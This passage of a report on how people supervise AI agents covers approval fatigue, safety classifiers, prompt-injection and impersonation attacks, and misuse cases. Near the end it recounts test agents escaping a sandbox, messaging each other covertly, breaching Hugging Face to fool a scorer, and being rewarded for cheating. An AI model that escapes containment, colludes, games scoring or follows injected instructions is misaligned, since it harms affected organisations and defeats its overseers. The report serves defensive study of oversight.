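An important weakness of the comparison is that nobody had designed the overreaching actions to get past the approver, whereas a criminal would choose a payment that looked routine. Attackers can also keep the evidence from reaching the approver. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 attack scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction tells the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack succeeds, the summary looks ordinary, and even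 a careful reader would have to open the mailbox to discover the missing message.

People who do look further may check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in its work but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that would have exposed those defects. A bookkeeper could make the same mistake by confirming that a forged invoice adds up and has an order number, which a competent forger would get right, when only the account number would reveal the fraud.

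Checking more cases also takes more time, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Experiments in which a person supervises an agent during a deliberate attack are rarer, although manipulative websites offer a convenient way to run them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), the same participants did tasks alone on such sites and also oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. They watched recordings of the agent and could pause them, as if it had stopped to ask for confirmation. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. Participants did not know that the study was about manipulation. Using recordings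 holds the agent's behaviour fixed, so any difference comes from the supervisor. It also makes supervision easy, because participants have little to do besides watch. An attacker would choose a time when the supervisor is busy, such as the end of the month for a bookkeeper.

### Persuading the supervisor

An attacker can also argue with the supervisor, and AI has made that easier. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In most of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person. Elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics and prepared for them, moved opinion 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a neutral chat did. The AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

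The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In a separate experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

The AI seems to have won mostly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it for two sessions. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

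The bookkeeper could get emails from such a persuader, posing as the timber supplier and answering every doubt within seconds. Her own AI assistant could also be the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with goals of its own might persuade the people who audit it, and a hijacked assistant could likewise argue convincingly for a fraudulent payment. They tested neither situation. Their participants were survey volunteers talking about politics or giving away a bonus, while a bookkeeper has her employer's money to protect and a procedure to follow. Changing someone's opinion of a policy by a few points is also very different from getting a bookkeeper to send £20,000 to a stranger.

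Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would hamper an attacker who wants to change the bookkeeper's preferences permanently. It would not matter if the attacker only needs her to approve one payment, because the payment clears the same day. It may not matter if the attacker needs her to change a setting, because the change stays in place after she has forgotten why she agreed to it.

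A firm could use the finding about length to protect itself by having the assistant present each payment for approval as a few fixed fields taken directly from the payment system, with no space for the assistant to add an argument. This would not address the supplier's emails, but it would keep the assistant from talking the reviewer into approving a payment.

### When the person helps

A person adds information only by telling the agent something useful, which a passive user in PRESENT never did. The opening consultation alone produced about half the gain, so a firm can get much of the benefit by having a bookkeeper brief the agent each morning and then leave it alone. However, the morning briefing then becomes the obvious target for an attacker.

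Whether the supervisor's later interventions are errors depends on how good the agent's proposals are compared with her own judgement, which is also the condition in the off-switch game. Zhu and colleagues built their assistant to outperform people at the chip game, and under that assumption overruling it was likely to be a mistake. The assumption fails when an attacker controls what the agent reads. No experiment here measures how far it fails, because none varied both whether a real supervisor was present and whether an attacker was. A study that did so would need at least four groups, one for each combination of supervisor and attacker present or absent, and ideally a fifth in which the attacker targets the supervisor instead of the model.

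Until someone runs the experiment, the best case for keeping an approver is that she can protect the firm when she has evidence that neither the agent nor the attacker has shaped, such as the supplier's old bank details or a telephone number she has used before. If she has only the agent's own summary, she will repeat the agent's mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise called a *veto window*, in which the agent acts on its own unless the user objects within a set time. This seems sensible for negotiating the price of timber, since it keeps the agent's proposals intact and a bad deal costs little. But it would be dangerous for a payment to a new account, because silence counts as approval and an attacker only has to wait until the bookkeeper is away.

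## Measurements of how people supervise deployed agents

People may supervise an agent differently in their own work than in an experiment. Some of the most detailed records of everyday use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In its manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic publishes this data and has a commercial interest in customers leaving the agent to run on its own.

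### What a high approval rate means

Users accept 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading, but also thinks that most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful user would approve too.

Suppose two bookkeepers each receive 1,000 payment requests, 10 of them fraudulent, and each rejects 30. One reads every request and rejects all 10 frauds along with 20 honest payments that look odd. The other rejects 30 at random.

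| | Requests approved | Frauds approved | Share of frauds approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 970 of 1,000 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Rejects 30 at random | 970 of 1,000 | 9.7 of 10 on average | 97% |

Both approve 97% of requests. To tell them apart, the firm needs to know what share of the harmful requests each one approves.

Other usage figures are only slightly more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger. The 97% also excludes actions that people no longer review. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either told the agent not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

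Anthropic therefore tried to measure the missing figure directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. In the invented risk calculation for the bookkeeper's firm, an approver does more harm than good once she misses about 82% of bad actions, and these testers missed 86.4%.

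That figure probably doesn't apply directly to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a bookkeeper who might have to explain a missing £20,000. The dangerous command was also obvious, whereas a criminal would try to make one look routine.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness could explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

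### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes.

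Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, supports the idea that approval is only part of supervision. The developers also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. It is less clear from Anthropic's usage figures whether this supervision keeps anyone safe. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Suspicion of an attack was not among the common reasons Anthropic listed. A user would also be too late to interrupt a payment that takes a second.

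Anthropic separately examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so these shares are probably too high. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half were in software engineering, while finance accounted for no more than a few per cent. Software is relatively easy to test before release, so bookkeeping may need a different kind of supervision.

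### Why people approve things they shouldn't

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, whereas automation bias can affect even someone who sees only one request a day. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Sending the bookkeeper fewer requests might reduce her fatigue, but it would not help much if she assumes the assistant has already checked the account number.

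Surveys suggest that both habits are common, though they rely on self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had stopped worrying because the requests all looked alike, which could reflect fatigue or growing trust.

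Knowing about the dangers may not make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, a sample they did not intend to be representative. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely. Among developers who carefully reviewed the finished code, 61% still often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers.

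Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. Many permission requests lack such detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined partly to user review. In 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script does not show what the script will do. An attacker may also falsify a request so that it describes a harmless action when the user is authorising a harmful one.

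Even clear approval requests can be too numerous for a person to review. Bengio and colleagues call human approval "often impractical" because some decisions happen too quickly and because human bias and error can make the risks worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer sequences of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. For the bookkeeper, that could mean approving the first payment to any new account but not the monthly timber invoice.

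Approvers may also lose the skill they need. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to intervene. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study that fits this account, in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI assistance. It is not known whether a bookkeeper who stops matching invoices by hand would get worse at spotting a false one.

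### Classifiers and sandboxes in place of the approver

Anthropic's alternative is *auto mode*, in which a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on three plans, which would bring auto mode to non-programmers.

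In Anthropic's first description of the system, the agent can read files, and edit them inside the current project, without a check. Other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent therefore cannot argue for a bad action, and hidden text in an invoice cannot reach the classifier directly. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first blocked. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user what to do.

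On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier's first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and its two passes together blocked 0.4%. Even at that low rate, mistaken blocks can outnumber correct ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of those, 10,000 actions would produce about eight correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones.

The published miss rates vary widely with the test.

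| Who checked | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 commands | 86.4% |
| Classifier | The same 1,053 commands | 11.0% |
| Early classifier | 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 17% |
| Early classifier | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Strengthened classifier | Attacks devised by Apollo Research | 7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The outside company Apollo Research designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports another outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The agent made many of the risky changes by editing files, which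 bypassed the classifier. These results suggest that a classifier is much better at stopping plainly dangerous commands than at judging vague instructions.

In the test with paid testers, adding a human approver to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

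Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users could choose their mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

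For prompt injection, the model behind the agent seems to matter more than the classifier. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attack attempts on each of several agents. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no added safeguards. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, so an automatic check reduced the risk considerably where the model was weaker. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and attacks tuned to each agent might succeed more often. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

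The classifier's mistakes also show how an operator's weakness can still affect what an agent does when her approval is no longer required. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. A thief with the bookkeeper's password can supply the consent that the classifier looks for, and so can the bookkeeper if a false supplier deceives her. Anthropic has added some prohibitions that a user's request cannot override in auto mode, such as a ban on sending secrets outside the organisation. But the user can leave auto mode or run the command herself, and a thief using her account may be able to do the same.

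A classifier can also miss effects that aren't visible in the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to update a database with a program that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had asked for. The paper instead proposes trying a command in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do no lasting damage, and giving the approver a short report of its effects. In this case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough reason to block the command.

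An agent can also work entirely in a sandbox. This limits the damage without relying on anyone's judgement, but Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that network access breaks the isolation. The bookkeeper's assistant could match invoices in a sandbox, but it would need network access to pay them.

### Accounts, permissions and logs

The damage from an agent's mistake depends on what the agent can access, whether a person or a classifier approves its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers were very or extremely concerned about excessive permissions, but only 53% restricted their agents' access. More concerned developers were not detectably more likely to use safeguards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative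 rights.

Such refusals protect less when an agent runs on its user's own machine, where passwords and access keys may be within reach. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent failed to log in to a service and began searching settings files for other credentials. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked that attempt.

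Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. The developers answered about their own work, so the survey does not measure how many firms let an agent log in as an employee. A firm that does this and keeps no separate log of the agent's actions cannot tell afterwards whether the employee, a thief or hidden text prompted a payment.

Missing records also make it hard to measure how often approvers fail in real work. Even the 52 real cases from inside Anthropic were recorded only because an agent attempted something dangerous and someone noticed and labelled it. A firm could instead test its own approvers. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its employees rely too much on AI. The bookkeeper's employer could occasionally add a fake payment with a wrong account number to her requests, make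 sure no money moves, and record whether she approves it. Each fake would give her one more request to read, so the firm would have to use them sparingly.

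## Attacks that reached an AI agent through its operator

A firm that keeps no record of what its agents do has to learn from attacks that other people have reported. Some are demonstrations by researchers on agents they set up themselves, and others are real attacks on companies and software developers. The attacks differ in whether the operator made a mistake and whether the agent gave the attacker anything that a stolen password alone would not have.

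### Demonstration: a stolen messaging account

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, launched in November 2025, that people run on their own computers and often control by text message. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested what a thief could do after taking over the Telegram account a user directs the agent from. Both work for Okta, which sells products meant to prevent this kind of attack. They assumed that the thief already had the account, perhaps through a forged login page, and that the user had given the agent full access to a computer, including Apple's Keychain, which stores passwords. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

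The intruder wanted an OAuth token for one of the user's accounts. Models usually resist sending secrets, so the intruder asked the agent to display the token on the computer's screen and keep it out of Telegram, supposedly for safety. The agent called this a "good instinct" and complied. The intruder then reset the agent, which erased the conversation, and asked for a screenshot. The agent sent a screenshot showing the token over Telegram.

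Kirk and Daly saw more resistance in other tests. Agents running on Claude often noticed suspicious requests, especially repeated ones, and stayed cautious for the rest of the chat. But an attacker who controls the operator's account can end the chat and start a new one with an agent that has no memory of the first. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk says that an attacker has to work "long and slow" to succeed. Yet in one of his own tests, an agent handed over the token for a test Gmail account on request, and only then warned that the user should revoke it.

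The user's earlier choices can also help the intruder. In another test, an agent acting as an IT helpdesk administrator sent the intruder a Wi-Fi password, which it could read because the user had once chosen "always allow" for some Keychain items. A user may choose that option just to stop the requests, but it also benefits whoever later controls the agent.

Without the agent, the thief could have used the Telegram account only to read the user's messages and write to the user's friends. The agent also gave the thief a way to reach passwords stored on a computer. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that investigated OpenClaw, notes that an attacker can also read the agent's configuration files and collect the credentials for any service connected to it. Someone who takes over one chat account can therefore gain access to everything the agent can access. Kirk and Daly's test shows that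 this attack is possible, but not how reliably it works, because they do not report how many times they tried it.

### Demonstration: posing as the owner

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* also ran on OpenClaw, but in a live setting. Each had an owner, but many other people could also reach it by email or on the chat service Discord. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account, permanent storage and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper documents eleven case studies, the last of which took place after the two weeks, and five further attempts that did not go as the researchers had expected.

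In three of these sixteen cases, somebody posed as the owner.

| What the impostor did | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the owner's display name in a channel where the agent had already refused requests | Ash (Kimi K2.5) | Refused |
| Used the copied name in a new private channel | Ash (Kimi K2.5) | Deleted its own files and gave the impostor control |
| Used the same method later to announce an invented emergency | Ash (Kimi K2.5) | Emailed the warning to all its contacts |
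| Wrote from a different email address, claiming that an impostor had the owner's accounts | Doug and Mira (Claude Opus 4.6) | Refused |

Ash refused at first because the impostor had changed their Discord name but still had the same permanent user ID. In the new channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and did not check the ID. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access to the impostor.

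The researcher had only copied a display name that others on the server could see. The attack worked partly because Ash's model accepted that name as proof of identity, and partly because its configuration gave it nothing better to check. Ash did not inherit this weakness from its owner, Chris. He had made no mistake, and nobody had deceived him or stolen his password.

The researcher could not have deleted those files without the agent, because a display name doesn't give anyone access to a server. Anyone could have emailed a false emergency, but Ash had a list of contacts and appeared to be acting for Chris. Within minutes, several participants were asking about the message.

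Doug and Mira recognised the email about stolen accounts as social engineering. They then checked on Discord, where their owner, Andy, replied that he was still their creator, and they took this as proof. The answer was correct, but a thief who controlled Andy's Discord account could have given the same one. The same caution would have shut out the real Andy if he had lost his accounts, since Doug rejected every alternative form of proof the sender offered. These refusals are little evidence of whether Claude resists impostors better than Kimi, because the two models faced different attacks.

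Some of the researchers got what they wanted without posing as anyone or relying on an operator's mistake. One complained to the agent Ash about a lost email, said time was running out, and received a list of 124 emails followed by the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

Impersonation still gives an attacker more power than ordinary persuasion. A researcher once pressed the agent Ash to make amends for publishing names without consent, until it agreed to leave the server. Ash repeated this promise for over an hour but dropped it as soon as its operator, Chris, said it could stay. Anyone who successfully impersonates Chris gains the same power to overrule everyone else.

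### Real attack: malware that gave orders to AI tools

Nx is a tool that developers use to build software. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that it is downloaded 4.6 million times a week from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx on npm. *npm attack uses AI prompts to steal creds, crypto-wallet keys* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that the attacker had first compromised one Nx developer's npm token, the credential that allows its holder to publish updates.

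Installing a malicious version also ran a hidden script. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* explains that the script checked whether the machine had command-line AI tools for Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q, and gave them written instructions to look for sensitive files. Snyk, a software security company, reports that the script started the tools with options that bypass their safeguards. The script then uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*.

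The developers had installed Nx, a well-known package, from its normal source, as developers routinely do. The malicious script then ran on their machines with their own access rights, which let it act as the operator of their AI tools. A tool had no obvious way to distinguish the script's instructions from ones the developer had typed. A permission request might have alerted someone, but the attacker had turned those requests off using settings that the tools' makers provide for users who don't want interruptions.

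Some of the AI tools apparently rejected the harmful prompts, while many carried them out. The evidence is *s1ngularity*, a post on kfchou's personal blog, which gives no figures. A refusal would have protected a victim only in part. Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, notes that the malware also stole access keys and npm tokens itself. The malware already had the developer's permissions, so the AI tools added no authority. They let the attacker search an unfamiliar machine without specifying every file in advance. Most of the harm was therefore possible without them, unlike in the Okta test.

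The number of victims is uncertain. The malicious versions were available for just over five hours. The Stack, a technology news site, reports hundreds of downloads, while Kurmi warned that thousands of developers might have been exposed. After the packages were removed, attackers used stolen tokens to make some victims' private code public, according to kfchou.

### Real attack: an agent that developers had not chosen

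At Cline, which makes a coding agent, an AI tool seems to have helped the attacker at an earlier stage. On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised party used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) identifies one change, an added command that installed OpenClaw on the same machine.

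*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, traces the attacker's access to the token to a prompt injection. Cline used an AI bot to sort problem reports that outsiders file on GitHub. The attacker put an instruction in the title of a report, and the bot carried it out. On this account, the attacker did not have to deceive anyone at Cline, but somebody there had set up a bot that acted on strangers' text and gave those strangers a way to get the token.

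The developers who installed the update trusted Cline as usual. StepSecurity recorded about 4,000 downloads, which is probably the source of the figure in the blog's title. But the number of downloads can differ from the number of machines, because automated build systems also install packages and one developer may install the same version twice. The update did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

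Cline says the release delivered no malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. That is true of the package, but the release left developers with an agent they had not decided to trust or configure, and which can have wide access to a computer. The attacker could just as well have used the token to distribute ordinary malware, as in the Nx attack. The AI bot therefore mattered more to this attack than OpenClaw did, because without the bot the attacker would have needed another way to get the token.

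### Real attack: the operator deceives the model

An attacker can also be the operator. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

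Claude is trained to resist such work, so the group's members lied to it, claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Security firms do attack their own clients with permission, and the technical work looks much the same with or without it. Claude had no way to ask the supposed clients whether they had agreed to the tests. The group's software also divided the campaign into small tasks that each seemed legitimate, and hid the wider purpose from Claude.

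In this case Claude had no innocent operator whose weakness it could inherit. Claude also began with no authority over the targets, though it collected stolen credentials as it went. It mostly provided the group with labour. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. The group could have done the same work without Claude, using the same standard tools, but it would have needed many more skilled people.

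The group kept a human in the loop throughout, approving the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. The approvers were the attackers themselves, so their approvals did not protect the victims. Claude's errors hindered the group more than the approvals did. Claude sometimes claimed to have working credentials when it did not, or presented public information as a discovery, so its operators had to check its results.

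A model can also reject a claim of authorised testing. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher named Sam told an agent that he had special privileges as a security tester, presented fake configuration commands and asked for help with harmful tasks. The agent refused more than 14 variations. Sam really was taking part in a security test, so the refusals show that a model can learn little from such a claim. His requests were openly harmful, however, and an agent that refuses them may still accept tasks that look routine, like those the espionage group sent.

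Later attackers copied the group's methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports the same methods among every class of attacker it investigated. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, and Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50. Anthropic describes in detail what these groups' agents did but not how the groups explained their requests to Claude, so these accounts do not show whether they also copied the false story about authorised testing.

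Some of the 2026 attackers stole API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to call a model, so that their activity appeared under an innocent operator's name. The victim also pays for the computing. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen API key gives access to the model but not to the victim's mailbox or bank, so the victim loses less than the user in the Okta test did.

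### How often such attacks fail

None of these cases has a reliable count of failed attempts. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers failed to pose as an owner before one found a method that worked, and the paper does not record every failed attempt. Its aim was to show that serious weaknesses exist, which requires only one success.

The group behind the espionage campaign broke into a handful of about 30 targets. That proportion measures how well the targets' defences held, not how often Claude refused to help. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own model, so it could not tell whether the group had tried other companies' models first.

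Collecting more cases from the same source leaves the same selection bias. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so the sample includes only users it caught. It may leave out people who gave up after one refusal and people who deceived the model without attracting attention. Anthropic also says it chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to ordinary attempts. The experiments on phishing emails give better estimates of how often a trick works, because the researchers knew how many emails they had sent.

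### What would have broken each chain

In the Okta test, the theft of the Telegram account would have mattered much less if the agent had been unable to open the Keychain. Kirk and Daly recommend tighter limits on access over better training of the model, since an agent cannot reveal a secret it never had. When an agent needs a password, the computer could require the user's fingerprint each time, which the thief in the test could not have supplied with only the user's chat account. A user who tires of the requests might choose "always allow" again, so an employer would do better to remove that option for important passwords.

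*Agents of Chaos* suggests countering the Discord impostor by writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that a copied name is not enough to pass as the owner in any channel. This would probably have stopped both successful impersonations. It would not stop a thief who has logged in to the owner's real account, because the ID would match. To guard against that, the agent needs someone it can reach outside the owner's accounts, such as a colleague who must confirm any order to delete the agent's files or write to all its contacts.

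Stopping the Nx attack early would have required protecting the publishing token. A long-lived token works for anyone who holds it until somebody revokes it. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, Cline switched to a publishing system that does not use such tokens after its own attack. The makers of the AI tools could have prevented other programs on the victims' machines from switching off permission requests. That would have stopped the attacker from using the AI tools to search, but the malware would still have stolen any keys it could find without them.

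Cline could have stopped the attack earlier by ensuring that the bot that read strangers' reports could not reach a publishing credential. It removed the bot's workflow afterwards. A faster response would also have reduced the damage. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but Cline did not replace it for almost eight hours.

The espionage campaign is the hardest to stop in this way, because the operator controlled everything Claude was told. A model that judges one task at a time cannot detect a campaign whose steps each look legitimate. The provider can monitor activity across sessions and accounts, and the group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. The provider could also require evidence of permission before allowing work against someone else's systems. A spy could forge a letter of permission, so the provider would have to contact the target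 directly. That would delay honest security testers, who sometimes need to start work the same day.

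## Incidents in which agents acted with no human directing each step

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several organisations without anyone telling them to. People had given the agents a task and left them to work on it without approving each action, though somebody could still stop them. These cases do not strictly involve an inherited vulnerability, because no attacker had deceived the operators or taken over an account. But they show what can go wrong when no human checks each action an agent takes.

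### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, cut off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private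 code repositories. They got in by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems and using credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet. The incident also affected a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of another service.

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved.

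The agents were trying to pass a test in which each had to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many agents had targets that were impossible to break into in the required way, but some soon worked out what the flags must be. They expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify any flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

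### Warnings that people missed

On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried to reach the internet anyway. By late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving each other messages and going online without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and those on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

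The agents' traffic then brought down an internal service on 4 July, and the investigation found that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI revoked their access, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI says that the managers handling incidents had not yet understood why the messages mattered.

OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The alarm that led to the discovery came two days later, when agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. The companies compared stolen credentials on 20 July and found that they matched.

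Some of the behaviour began in training, which OpenAI's review found had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent was assigned to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have touched.

### Company tests that reached real organisations

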